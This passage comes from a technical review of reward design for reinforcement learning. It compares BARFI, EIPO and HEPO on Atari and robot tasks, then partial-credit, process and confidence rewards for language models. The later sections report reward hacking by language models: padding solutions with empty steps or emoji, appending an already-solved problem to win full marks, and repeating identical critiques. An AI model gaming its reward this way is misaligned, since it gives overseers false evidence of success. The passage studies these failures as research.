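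Chen and colleagues compared a constant weight on the RND bonus with one that faded linearly, using Atari games. Both versions also rescaled the game score by a running estimate of its spread. Fading the bonus helped overall, but the effect varied a lot between games. The mean score rose from 16,885 to 32,326 in Star Gunner but fell from 58,778 to 44,684 in Road Runner. A schedule can't respond to such differences because it doesn't depend on how the agent is doing.

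### Learning the weights

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, have the program learn separate weights for each state. (The lead author is not the Gupta of the 2022 maze study.) Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

$$r_w(s,a) = w_1(s,a) + w_2(s)\,r(s,a) + w_3(s)\,f(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $f$ is a heuristic reward from the designer and the program learns all three $w$ functions. Training has two loops. The inner loop trains a policy on $r_w$ with a discount factor $\gamma'$. The outer loop then changes $w$ and $\gamma'$ to maximise

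$$J_r(\pi_{w,\gamma'}) - c\,\gamma',$$

where $\pi_{w,\gamma'}$ is the policy the inner loop arrives at, $J_r$ is its expected task return and $c$ is a constant. If the heuristic reward leads to policies that do the task badly, the outer loop can lower $w_3$ to zero or make it negative.

Without the second term, the program could leave out the heuristic reward from the start, since the best policy for the task reward alone is already the right one. The penalty on $\gamma'$ favours rewards that let an agent learn while looking only a few steps ahead, much as HuRL uses a heuristic to shorten the planning horizon.

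To improve $w$, the outer loop needs to know how the final policy would change if $w$ changed a little. Retraining from scratch for every small change would be far too slow. BARFI instead uses the fact that the inner loop stops when its average update $u$ is zero. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, differentiating the condition $u(\theta, w) = 0$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = -\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial u}{\partial w}.$$

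For example, with one parameter and $u = w - 2\theta$, training would stop at $\theta = w/2$, and the formula gives the correct slope of 1/2. A neural network has far too many parameters to compute the inverse directly, so BARFI approximates it with a series. The calculation assumes that the inner loop settles on a fixed policy.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and bad heuristic rewards. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score up to 500. One heuristic rewarded the actions of a good policy, and another rewarded those of a very poor one. In Mountain Car, where the best scores were close to 1, one heuristic rewarded a good strategy and the other rewarded speed. The table shows mean task performance.

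| How the heuristic enters training | CartPole, good | CartPole, bad | Mountain Car, good | Mountain Car, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the task reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases, though it gave up a little when the heuristic was good.

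Using the heuristic as a potential did the reverse of what one would expect in CartPole. The reason is probably that this heuristic depends on the action. The added reward was $\gamma f(s',a') - f(s,a)$, and the additions cancel as they do for an ordinary potential, leaving $-f(s,a)$ from any step onwards. The return the agent should expect from an action therefore changes from $Q(s,a)$ to

$$Q(s,a) - f(s,a).$$

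Unlike an ordinary potential, this subtracts the most from the actions the heuristic recommends, so it steers the agent away from them whether they are good or bad. Gupta and colleagues give the related explanation that the added reward is slightly negative whenever the agent keeps acting well.

In a grid world, the researchers gave a reward of 50 for entering the central square and 100 for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that entered the centre on every second step forever would collect about 2,500, so simply adding the two rewards favours returning to the centre over reaching the goal. BARFI learned to turn the reward for the central square into a penalty. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the heuristic was a penalty for using force. All methods learned to run with the normal penalty, but when it was four times as large, only BARFI and a slower variant of it made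 progress.

The outer loop evaluates rewards by the task return they lead to, so it gets little useful information until the agent collects some task reward. This wasn't a problem in CartPole, where the agent earns task reward for every step the pole stays up. If a goal is so hard to find that no policy from the inner loop reaches it, the task return provides no basis for choosing between good and bad weights.

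The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes ExploRS, a method that adds a count bonus to a learned reward. The bonus can lead the agent to the goal before the learned reward contains anything useful. The thesis tests ExploRS in small environments, including a chain of states and a set of rooms, each with and without distractor states. It also describes a method in which a teacher adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. The teacher must already know the optimal policy, so this method is less useful to a designer who is training an agent to find one.

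### A constraint instead of a weight

Chen and colleagues take a different approach. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), sets a requirement for task performance and lets the program work out the weight that meets it:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + \lambda J_f(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi').$$

In this formula, $J_f$ is the expected return from the intrinsic reward. EIPO thus aims for the policy that collects the most intrinsic reward among those that do the task as well as possible. If training could solve this problem exactly, adding the intrinsic reward would never reduce the agent's task reward.

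The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy, $\pi_{\text{task}}$, on the task reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. It then applies a standard technique for constrained problems, which replaces the constraint with an extra term and a multiplier $\alpha \geq 0$:

$$L(\pi,\alpha) = J_r(\pi) + \lambda J_f(\pi) + \alpha\big(J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{task}})\big).$$

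For a given $\alpha$, the last return doesn't depend on $\pi$. Maximising $L$ is therefore the same as training the mixed policy $\pi$ on the reward

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_t + \lambda f_t.$$

The multiplier is an extra weight on the task reward. After training the policies for a while, the program updates it with a step size $\beta$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\big(J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{task}})\big).$$

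If the mixed policy collects less task reward than the task-only policy, the difference is negative and $\alpha$ rises. If the mixed policy collects more, $\alpha$ falls, though never below zero, and the intrinsic reward gains influence.

The walking robot from earlier illustrates this, although its added reward is heuristic. With a weight of 2 on the style reward and $\alpha = 0$, the human-like gait has a total of $3 + 2 = 5$ and the odd-looking gait a total of 4, so the robot walks like a human. If the task-only policy has found the faster, odd-looking gait, the mixed policy is 1 metre per second slower, and with $\beta = 0.5$, $\alpha$ rises by 0.5 at each update. After three updates $\alpha$ is 1.5, and the totals are $2.5 \times 3 + 2 = 9.5$ for the human-like gait and $2.5 \times 4 = 10$ for the odd-looking one. The robot switches to the odd-looking gait, the speed difference drops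 to zero and $\alpha$ stops rising.

In practice, EIPO repeats three steps:

1. It collects experience with the mixed policy and uses it to improve the task-only policy, until the objective stops improving.
2. It collects experience with the task-only policy and uses it to improve the mixed policy, again until progress stops.
3. It updates $\alpha$.

Learning from another policy's experience requires a correction for how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions. PPO limits the size of this correction, so the approach works only while the two policies stay fairly similar. The policy that collects the experience keeps training on its own reward.

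EIPO still uses $\lambda$. The intrinsic reward's weight relative to the task reward is $\lambda/(1+\alpha)$, which is at most $\lambda$ and can approach zero but never reach it.

### EIPO in a corridor and in Atari games

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small 2D world designed to distract the agent. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 pixels around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot at the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains dots that move to new random places in each episode, so they keep producing RND bonuses throughout training.

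EIPO collected the most task reward on average over five runs. The agent without a bonus was slightly behind, perhaps because it never found the goal in some runs. RND did worse than both because the dots distracted it. EIPO's multiplier fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off while the agent was discovering the goal, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO therefore favoured exploration at first and the task later, without a schedule.

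The main experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. Most runs lasted about 49 million frames, but those on Montezuma's Revenge lasted twice as long. Chen and colleagues report a "probability of improvement", the chance that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of another on the same game, with ties counting as half. This measure ignores the size of the difference. Compared with PPO trained on the game score alone, RND had a probability of improvement of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) and EIPO had one of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). EIPO therefore helped more often than not, while the bonus on its own was about as likely to hurt as to help, as Taïga and colleagues had also found.

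The scores for individual games are more mixed. The table shows mean scores in five of them. The last three columns use the rescaled game score.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, rescaled | RND, fading | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
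| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 137,036 |

Chen and colleagues use James Bond as one of two games to introduce EIPO, because RND does so badly there and EIPO so well. But rescaling the score alone brought RND back to the level of task-only training, so the constraint accounts for only a small part of the recovery. In Star Gunner, rescaling hardly helped and EIPO scored three times as much. Across all the games, EIPO was more likely than not to beat every alternative, including rescaled RND.

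Chen and colleagues write that EIPO matched or beat task-only training in every game. But its mean score was 9% lower in Crazy Climber and 11% lower in Gopher, where it also lost the large benefit that RND brought. With so few runs per game, some of these differences may be due to chance.

They also checked whether EIPO gives up the benefit of a bonus in games where exploration is useful. For the 30 games in which RND beat task-only training, they divided each method's score by PPO's, after subtracting the score of a random agent. The mean was 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND, but Montezuma's Revenge determines these means almost entirely. PPO scored only about 0.2 on that game, so it alone contributes over 400 to EIPO's mean. The medians are more informative. They were 1.22 for RND, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.05 for RND with a rescaled score, so EIPO kept about half of RND's typical advantage over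 PPO.

Chen and colleagues trained RND with five different fixed weights in each of six games. No single weight worked well in all six, and EIPO did better without being tuned for each game. The best weight for each game was also hard for a designer to guess. In James Bond, which is considered easy to explore, a large weight on the bonus worked better than a very small one.

EIPO beat the fading schedule with a probability of 0.59. In most games, its multiplier rose during training, which has a similar effect to fading the bonus. But in Carnival the multiplier fell towards the end, just as the score jumped. A schedule that only reduces the bonus would have prevented this late return to exploration.

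EIPO worked less well with ICM as the intrinsic reward. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, and ICM rewards the agent for these hard-to-predict images. EIPO reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. It also did poorly in Enduro with ICM, which Chen and colleagues think happened because EIPO can't turn the intrinsic reward off completely. They had reused the starting value and step size of $\alpha$ from the RND experiments, so better settings might have helped.

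### Why HEPO compares against a different policy

EIPO's constraint is only as strict as its task-only policy is good. If the walking robot's task-only policy keeps falling over and averages 0.5 metres per second, a human-like gait easily beats it, and $\alpha$ falls to zero. In many robot tasks, an agent trained on a sparse reward alone learns very little, so the constraint is easy to meet.

Lee and colleagues therefore compare against a policy $\pi_H$ trained on the heuristic reward alone. Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), has the objective

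$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + J_f(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi) \geq J_r(\pi_H),$$

where $f$ is now the heuristic reward. They call this aim policy improvement, in contrast to policy invariance. Designers usually have a heuristic reward that already works to some extent, and they want a policy that does the task at least as well as the one it produces.

The multiplier works as it does in EIPO. HEPO trains the main policy on $(1+\alpha)r_t + f_t$, raises $\alpha$ when that policy does worse at the task than $\pi_H$, and lowers $\alpha$ when it does better. HEPO collects experience more simply than EIPO, with each policy producing half of it in every round and both training on all of it, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary PPO. It starts with $\alpha = 0$ and smooths the updates to $\alpha$ by using the median of the last eight estimates of the performance difference.

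A short calculation shows that a perfect optimiser would never need this constraint. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest sum $J_r + J_f$. Then

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_H) \;\geq\; J_f(\pi_H) - J_f(\pi^*) \;\geq\; 0.$$

The first inequality holds because no policy has a higher sum than $\pi^*$, and the second because no policy has a higher heuristic return than $\pi_H$. The best policy for the plain sum is therefore at least as good at the task as the heuristic policy.

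If the heuristic reward changes the optimum, HEPO's constraint doesn't correct it. In the example of the robot with the style reward, the policy trained on style alone walks like a human at 3 metres per second, so a human-like gait meets the constraint, $\alpha$ stays at zero and the robot never has to find the faster gait. HEPO can help when training on the plain sum gets stuck or runs out of time while still performing worse than the heuristic policy. This fits the 2024 version of Lee and colleagues' paper, which presents the idea as a principle for training with limited data.

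### HEPO on robot tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 that involve two robot hands. Experts had put a lot of work into the heuristic rewards for these tasks. Each method used PPO and ran five times per task. They scaled the task return so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone scores 1, then took the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of runs.

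HEPO did best. It had a 62% probability of beating heuristic-only training, and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 50%. None of the alternatives managed to beat heuristic-only training overall:

- *Task reward only* generally did worse than training with heuristics.
- *A potential-based reward* did no better than the task reward alone.
- *EIPO and HuRL* beat the task reward alone.
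- *The plain sum of task and heuristic reward* came slightly behind the heuristic reward alone.

The last result is a sign that training was far from perfect, because a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with the plain sum. Lee and colleagues suggest that the weight was wrong for many of the tasks. They had chosen $\lambda = 1$ after trying several values on three tasks. On those tasks, the plain sum's performance was sensitive to the weight, while HEPO worked well over a wide range of weights.

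On the same three tasks, HEPO performed notably worse when it used the task-only policy for comparison, as EIPO does, and sometimes worse than heuristic-only training. Performance also fell when the two policies took turns collecting experience. Since the constraint has no effect on the ideal solution, part of HEPO's advantage may come from sharing experience, which lets the main policy learn from whatever the heuristic policy achieves.

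The next experiment used the twelve rewards that graduate students had written for the cabinet task. The students wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched videos of it and revised the reward. Half of them worked with PPO and half with HEPO, so that the rewards as a group would not favour either method. Lee and colleagues then trained agents on all twelve rewards. In the table, a score of 1 is the performance of PPO with the experts' reward.

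| Method | Interquartile mean | 95% interval | Probability of beating heuristic-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic reward only | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.52 | – |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Potential-based | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.22 |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.03 | 0.73 |

Agents trained with HEPO on amateur rewards performed nearly as well as agents trained with PPO on the experts' reward. HEPO significantly outperformed heuristic-only training for nine of the twelve rewards. Some of the rewards had sensible terms but unusual weights. For instance, one student gave the action penalty a weight of 1, where the experts used 7.5. HEPO seems to cope with such errors better than PPO does.

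The two rewards with the wrong sign in the distance term are a harder test of the idea. A policy that learns from such a reward to stay away from the cabinet never opens the drawer, so its task return is zero. The constraint is then $J_r(\pi) \geq 0$, which every policy meets, so it never raises $\alpha$. HEPO in effect trains on the plain sum with some useless extra experience.

The comparison on the students' rewards doesn't include the plain sum, which makes the gap between 0.44 and 0.94 hard to interpret. HEPO's agents receive the task reward and heuristic-only agents never do, so some of the improvement may come just from adding the task reward.

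In the 2024 version, Lee and colleagues claim that HEPO consistently outperforms the heuristic policy "regardless of the heuristic rewards' quality". The results don't quite support that. A 62% probability of improvement means that HEPO wins most comparisons but fails to win a large share of them. Its performance also depended strongly on the heuristic, with a correlation of 0.9 with the performance of heuristic-only training across the twelve student rewards.

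### HEPO with an exploration bonus

An appendix to the paper by Lee and colleagues applies HEPO to an intrinsic reward in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The RND bonus replaces the heuristic reward, so the policy used for comparison trains only on novelty. HEPO scored higher than EIPO. It also reached about the same score as PPO with an RND bonus, using a fifth of the 2 billion frames PPO had used.

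Montezuma's Revenge suits HEPO's constraint particularly well. Task-only training scores almost nothing on it, so EIPO's constraint is very easy to meet, while an agent that looks for new rooms picks up points along the way. In a game where exploring doesn't help the score, the novelty-only policy would be weaker than the task-only one, and EIPO's constraint would protect the agent better. The appendix tests exploration bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, so it doesn't show whether HEPO would match EIPO's results across 61 games.

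A designer could in principle require the agent to do at least as well as whichever of the two policies is better at the time. This would cover both kinds of game, but it would mean training a third policy.

### Was the potential-based baseline a fair test?

Lee and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that the guarantee of policy invariance "rarely holds in practice". Their potential-based agents trained on

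$$r_t + \gamma h_{t+1} - h_t,$$

where $h_t = h(s_t,a_t)$ is the heuristic reward itself. This is a convenient choice, because every task already comes with a heuristic reward, but it has several problems.

Ng and colleagues' theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but many of these heuristic rewards also depend on the action. As in the CartPole experiment, the expected return from an action then becomes $Q(s,a) - h(s,a)$. The cabinet reward includes a penalty of 7.5 times the sum of the squared motor commands, and subtracting $h$ turns this penalty into a bonus. A command of 0.5 to a single motor would raise the action's value by $7.5 \times 0.25 \approx 1.9$, while opening the drawer past the threshold earns a task reward of 1 per step. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to use as much force as possible. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to such a reward,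 so the reward's failure isn't evidence against the guarantee.

The two helicopter tasks don't have this flaw. Their heuristic reward depends only on the robot's position and movement, so the potential is valid. It may still be a poor potential, because a heuristic reward measures how good the current moment is, not how much the agent can earn from there. For example, the cabinet's distance term rises from 0.25 to 0.64 when the gripper moves from a distance of 1 to 0.5. An agent trained directly on the heuristic earns the extra 0.39 at every later step for as long as it stays there, which adds up to about 39 after discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the term is used as a potential instead, the same movement earns about 0.38 once.

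Even a better potential might not have helped PPO much. Gupta and colleagues prove that in the simplest policy-gradient methods, a potential-based reward does not change the average update and can make individual updates noisier. This result applies only approximately to PPO, which relies on learned estimates of future reward, but it is consistent with the finding that potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone.

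The HuRL baseline has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues gave HuRL the heuristic reward instead of an estimate of future return, and their printed formula leaves out the shorter discount factor. When they ran HEPO in HuRL's own code, on a robot-reaching task for which HuRL had been tuned, HEPO only matched HuRL.

The baselines show that a designer who plugs an existing heuristic reward into a potential-based formula can expect poor results. Whether policy invariance itself is a bad aim for robot tasks remains open. A fairer test would use a potential that depends only on the state and approximates future task return. HEPO already trains a network to estimate the heuristic policy's expected task return from each state, and that estimate would be a natural candidate for the potential.

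### Limits of the constrained methods

HEPO isn't guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the task, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. EIPO would have that guarantee if it could compare against the best task policy, but it compares against whatever its task-only policy has learned so far. When both of its policies are stuck at the same poor level, their difference in performance is zero and $\alpha$ doesn't change.

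Both methods also have to train two policies. For Atari games, EIPO saves memory by having the two policies share most of one neural network, but improving one policy may then make the other worse. Lee and colleagues expect that memory demands could make HEPO harder to use with large language models, and suggest looking for a version that needs only one policy.

A more basic limit is that EIPO, HEPO and BARFI all treat the task reward as the final measure of success. In CoastRunners, for example, $\alpha$ would rise if the boat circled less and its score fell below the comparison policy's.

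With heuristic rewards, training may also discard something the designer cares about. In the cabinet task, only the heuristic reward discourages rough handling. Suppose that wrenching the drawer open adds 1 to the expected task return but incurs 5 in penalties. At $\alpha = 0$, the agent does better by being gentle. If the main policy falls behind the heuristic policy and $\alpha$ rises above 4, the agent does better by wrenching. BARFI could even learn to ignore the penalties altogether. In each case the task return would improve. Lee and colleagues measured task return, so their results don't show whether the arms trained with HEPO treated the drawer more roughly than those trained on the heuristic reward alone.

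## Does the comparison hold for language models?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning applies to such a model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes from a fixed rule or another trained model. The rewards from games and robotics then have these counterparts:

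| Reward | Games and robotics | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Game score, opened drawer | A correct final answer, or a completed task |
| Heuristic reward | Moving closer to the goal | Correct intermediate steps, partly met requirements, the right format |
| Intrinsic reward | Rarely seen or badly predicted states | Responses that are unusual for the model, or about which it is uncertain |

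Some papers also use "intrinsic" for a reward based on the model's confidence in its own output. Like a novelty bonus, this reward is computed from the model, but it encourages the model to repeat what it already considers likely instead of trying something different.

Many of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, and response $i$ receives the score

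$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with positive scores more probable. If every response fails, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight responses that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^8$, which is about 8% for $p = 0.01$ and 83% for $p = 0.2$.

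A robot that starts with random movements may have a $p$ close to zero, but a pretrained language model often doesn't. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-3B solved 54% of a set of competition maths problems before any reinforcement learning. Such a model depends less on an added reward to reach its first success.

### Partial credit for travel plans

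*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent receives a request, such as a three-day trip for one person on a budget of $1,400. It looks up flights, hotels and restaurants with six search tools, then writes an itinerary.

A program checks each travel plan against two groups of rules. Commonsense rules forbid things like invented hotels and repeated restaurants, and hard constraints include the budget and the traveller's preferences. For each group, the plan gets a micro score, which is the share of rules it meets, and a macro score, which is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. A plan succeeds only if both macro scores are 1.

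The four training rewards use these scores differently:

- *Dense* adds up the sub-scores, including the micro scores.
- *Semi-sparse* adds the two macro scores and another point for success.
- *Success only* pays 1 for a successful plan and 0 for any other.
- *Dense to sparse* uses the dense reward for two passes through the training data, the semi-sparse reward for two and the success reward for one.

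All four rewards arrive only when the plan is finished, so "dense" here means more finely graded, not more frequent. Because a successful plan earns the maximum under each, a planner that could always succeed would have no reason to do anything else, but a weaker planner might. Under the semi-sparse reward, success is worth 3 and meeting only the commonsense rules is worth 1, so a plan sure to meet those rules earns more on average than one that succeeds less than a third of the time and otherwise earns nothing.

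Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models almost never succeeded at first, so the researchers trained them to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 synthetic requests, with eight attempts at each. The table gives the success rate on 1,000 test requests and the average accuracy on seven sets of general-knowledge questions, for which the models could search Wikipedia.

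| Training | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Dense to sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

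Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from a reward that starts dense and becomes sparse, while the 7B model does best with the dense reward throughout. The dense-to-sparse reward also made the two smaller models learn faster. Success-only training scored 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best reward at each size. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, and they report only one result per setting. The 7B model's 5.8-point gap between the dense and dense-to-sparse rewards is harder to attribute to chance.

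Partial credit did not lower final performance on the travel task. One reason may be that, unlike the distance reward in the mazes, it rewards things the task itself requires.

On the general-knowledge questions, the 7B model scored 5.2 points lower after training with the dense reward than after imitation alone, which Wu and colleagues blame on "overly dense rewards". But success-only training also lowered the 7B model's score, by 3.2 points, and at 1.5B it did worse than the dense reward, so density can't be the whole explanation. The semi-sparse reward was the only one that improved on imitation at all three sizes.

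### Paying for each step

Other heuristic rewards score the reasoning as the model writes it. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. Its scores indicate where a solution went wrong, which a check of the final answer can't do.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found an early example of reward hacking with a process reward model (PRM). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems using PPO, with 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored over 0.1 each, and the total return was 146, about the same as the reward for 29 correct answers.

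This is the same problem as the bicycle's circling. Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. Let $q_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps.

*Clip* replaces $q_k$ with $\min(q_k - \eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold. The reward is negative for steps that score below the threshold and zero for all others, so adding steps can't raise the total.

*Delta* pays $q_k - q_{k+1}$ for each step up to $K-2$, then $q_{K-1}$ for the next, and leaves the last step to the task reward. From step $k$ onwards, these payments add up to

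$$(q_k - q_{k+1}) + (q_{k+1} - q_{k+2}) + \cdots + q_{K-1} = q_k,$$

however many steps follow. The sum telescopes as a potential-based reward does, but with the opposite sign, so Delta adds the PRM's score to the value of each step.

Delta can therefore still change the best policy, but only to a limited extent. The PRM scores of two possible steps can differ by at most 1, and a correct answer gives a reward of 5. So the PRM can't make a step preferable if choosing that step lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

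The next table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The first column is for a model that always writes its most probable token, and the second is for one that samples each token according to its probability.

| Training reward | Most probable token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer and step scores, after one of five passes | 11.16% | 14.68% |
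| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Rewarding the model with raw step scores left it worse than before training. The remedies prevented this, but together they improved results by only about one point over rewarding correct answers alone. The combination helped on nearly every measure across six models, which makes the small gain more credible.

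Later work found the same weakness in more carefully designed rewards. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%. An average doesn't grow just because a solution is longer, but easy steps can raise it. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions split into several calculations. In other runs, the model failed to solve the given problem, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and the reward model gave the response full marks.

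*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques that resemble human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. With a more balanced measure, it repeated identical critiques in long runs, and its outcome reward fell while its process reward rose. The researchers then had the program that compares critiques check for repetition first.

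Changing how the step scores combine is a more general remedy. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum of step scores with the lowest one. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, adding ten steps that score 0.5 raises the sum from 1.9 to 6.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Training with the sum collapsed at the start, while training with the minimum, using step rewards alone, matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. Adding a 10% share of checked answers reduced the exploitation further and produced the best model.

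Heuristic rewards can speed up learning for language models without a clear loss in final performance, if the program combines them suitably. In the same study, a flaw in the task reward itself made training collapse within five updates, because the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) instead ties the reward for each step to the final result. Under two existing step rewards, the training reward rose quickly while responses became repetitive and accuracy fell. Tying the reward to the result avoided this. Both this method and taking the minimum avoid the second policy that HEPO requires, which would take a lot of compute for large models.

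Step rewards can also favour shorter solutions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct, so every step has a reward of zero or less. A step with a probability of 0.9 has a reward of about −0.11. Adding extra steps therefore no longer increases the total reward, but skipping a necessary step can.

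Step rewards don't always provide a useful signal. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested rules, judgements by another model and measures of uncertainty, and found no step reward that worked across three model sizes and two datasets. Plausible designs were specific to one kind of problem, such as linear algebra or logical inference. Designers of robot rewards have the same difficulty when they move from cabinet tasks to walking.

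### Rewards for being confident

A confidence reward needs no answer key. Zhao and colleagues replaced the task reward with self-certainty, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution $U$ over all tokens:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. With only two possible tokens, self-certainty is 0 if both have a probability of 50% and about 0.51 if the split is 90% to 10%.

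They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 7,500 maths problems, using either this reward or one based on the correct answers. GSM8K is a benchmark of school maths problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | Correct answers, 10 steps | Confidence, 10 steps | Correct answers, final | Confidence, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 75.8% | 81.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH | 54.4% | 59.6% | 61.8% | 63.6% | 61.2% |

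The learning curves cross, as the common claim about heuristic and intrinsic rewards predicts, but here the reward that produces faster learning at first is the one the model generates itself. The final model trained on confidence was also better at writing code, which neither model had practised. It scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 8.5% for the model trained on correct answers.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a larger decline when they tested self-certainty and two related confidence rewards on several models in a similar set-up. Performance generally rose for about 20 training steps, then fell, eventually below its starting level. But Qwen2.5-Math, which had already trained on a large amount of mathematics, kept improving.

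Much of the early gain came from formatting. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to about 500 MATH problems by whether each was right and whether it was in the required format.

| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives 235 as the last total, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong. A benchmark that accepts only correctly formatted answers would show 28 more successes after 20 steps, although the model found two fewer right answers. Some of the rapid early improvement in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause. Their smaller model scored only 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it produced repetitive nonsense.

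Zhang and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that these rewards lower the entropy of the policy's choice of tokens. In their experiments, words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer as entropy fell. These words often mark where the model reconsiders, so the researchers argue that it began to settle on its first idea too soon. Models with high entropy before training gained the most, while models already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

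*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) found the same rise and fall across a wider set of methods, including rewards for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. The paper shows that these methods sharpen the model's existing preferences. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time, training pushes it towards 100%. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50%, training pushes it towards the wrong one.

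The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's initial preferences than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when all the initial preferences were wrong. He and colleagues therefore think confidence rewards can be useful for brief training on a few problems at hand.

GRPO's scoring may make the decline worse. Once a model is very confident, its responses differ little in confidence, but GRPO magnifies these small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. The reward for becoming even more confident therefore doesn't fade the way a count bonus does.

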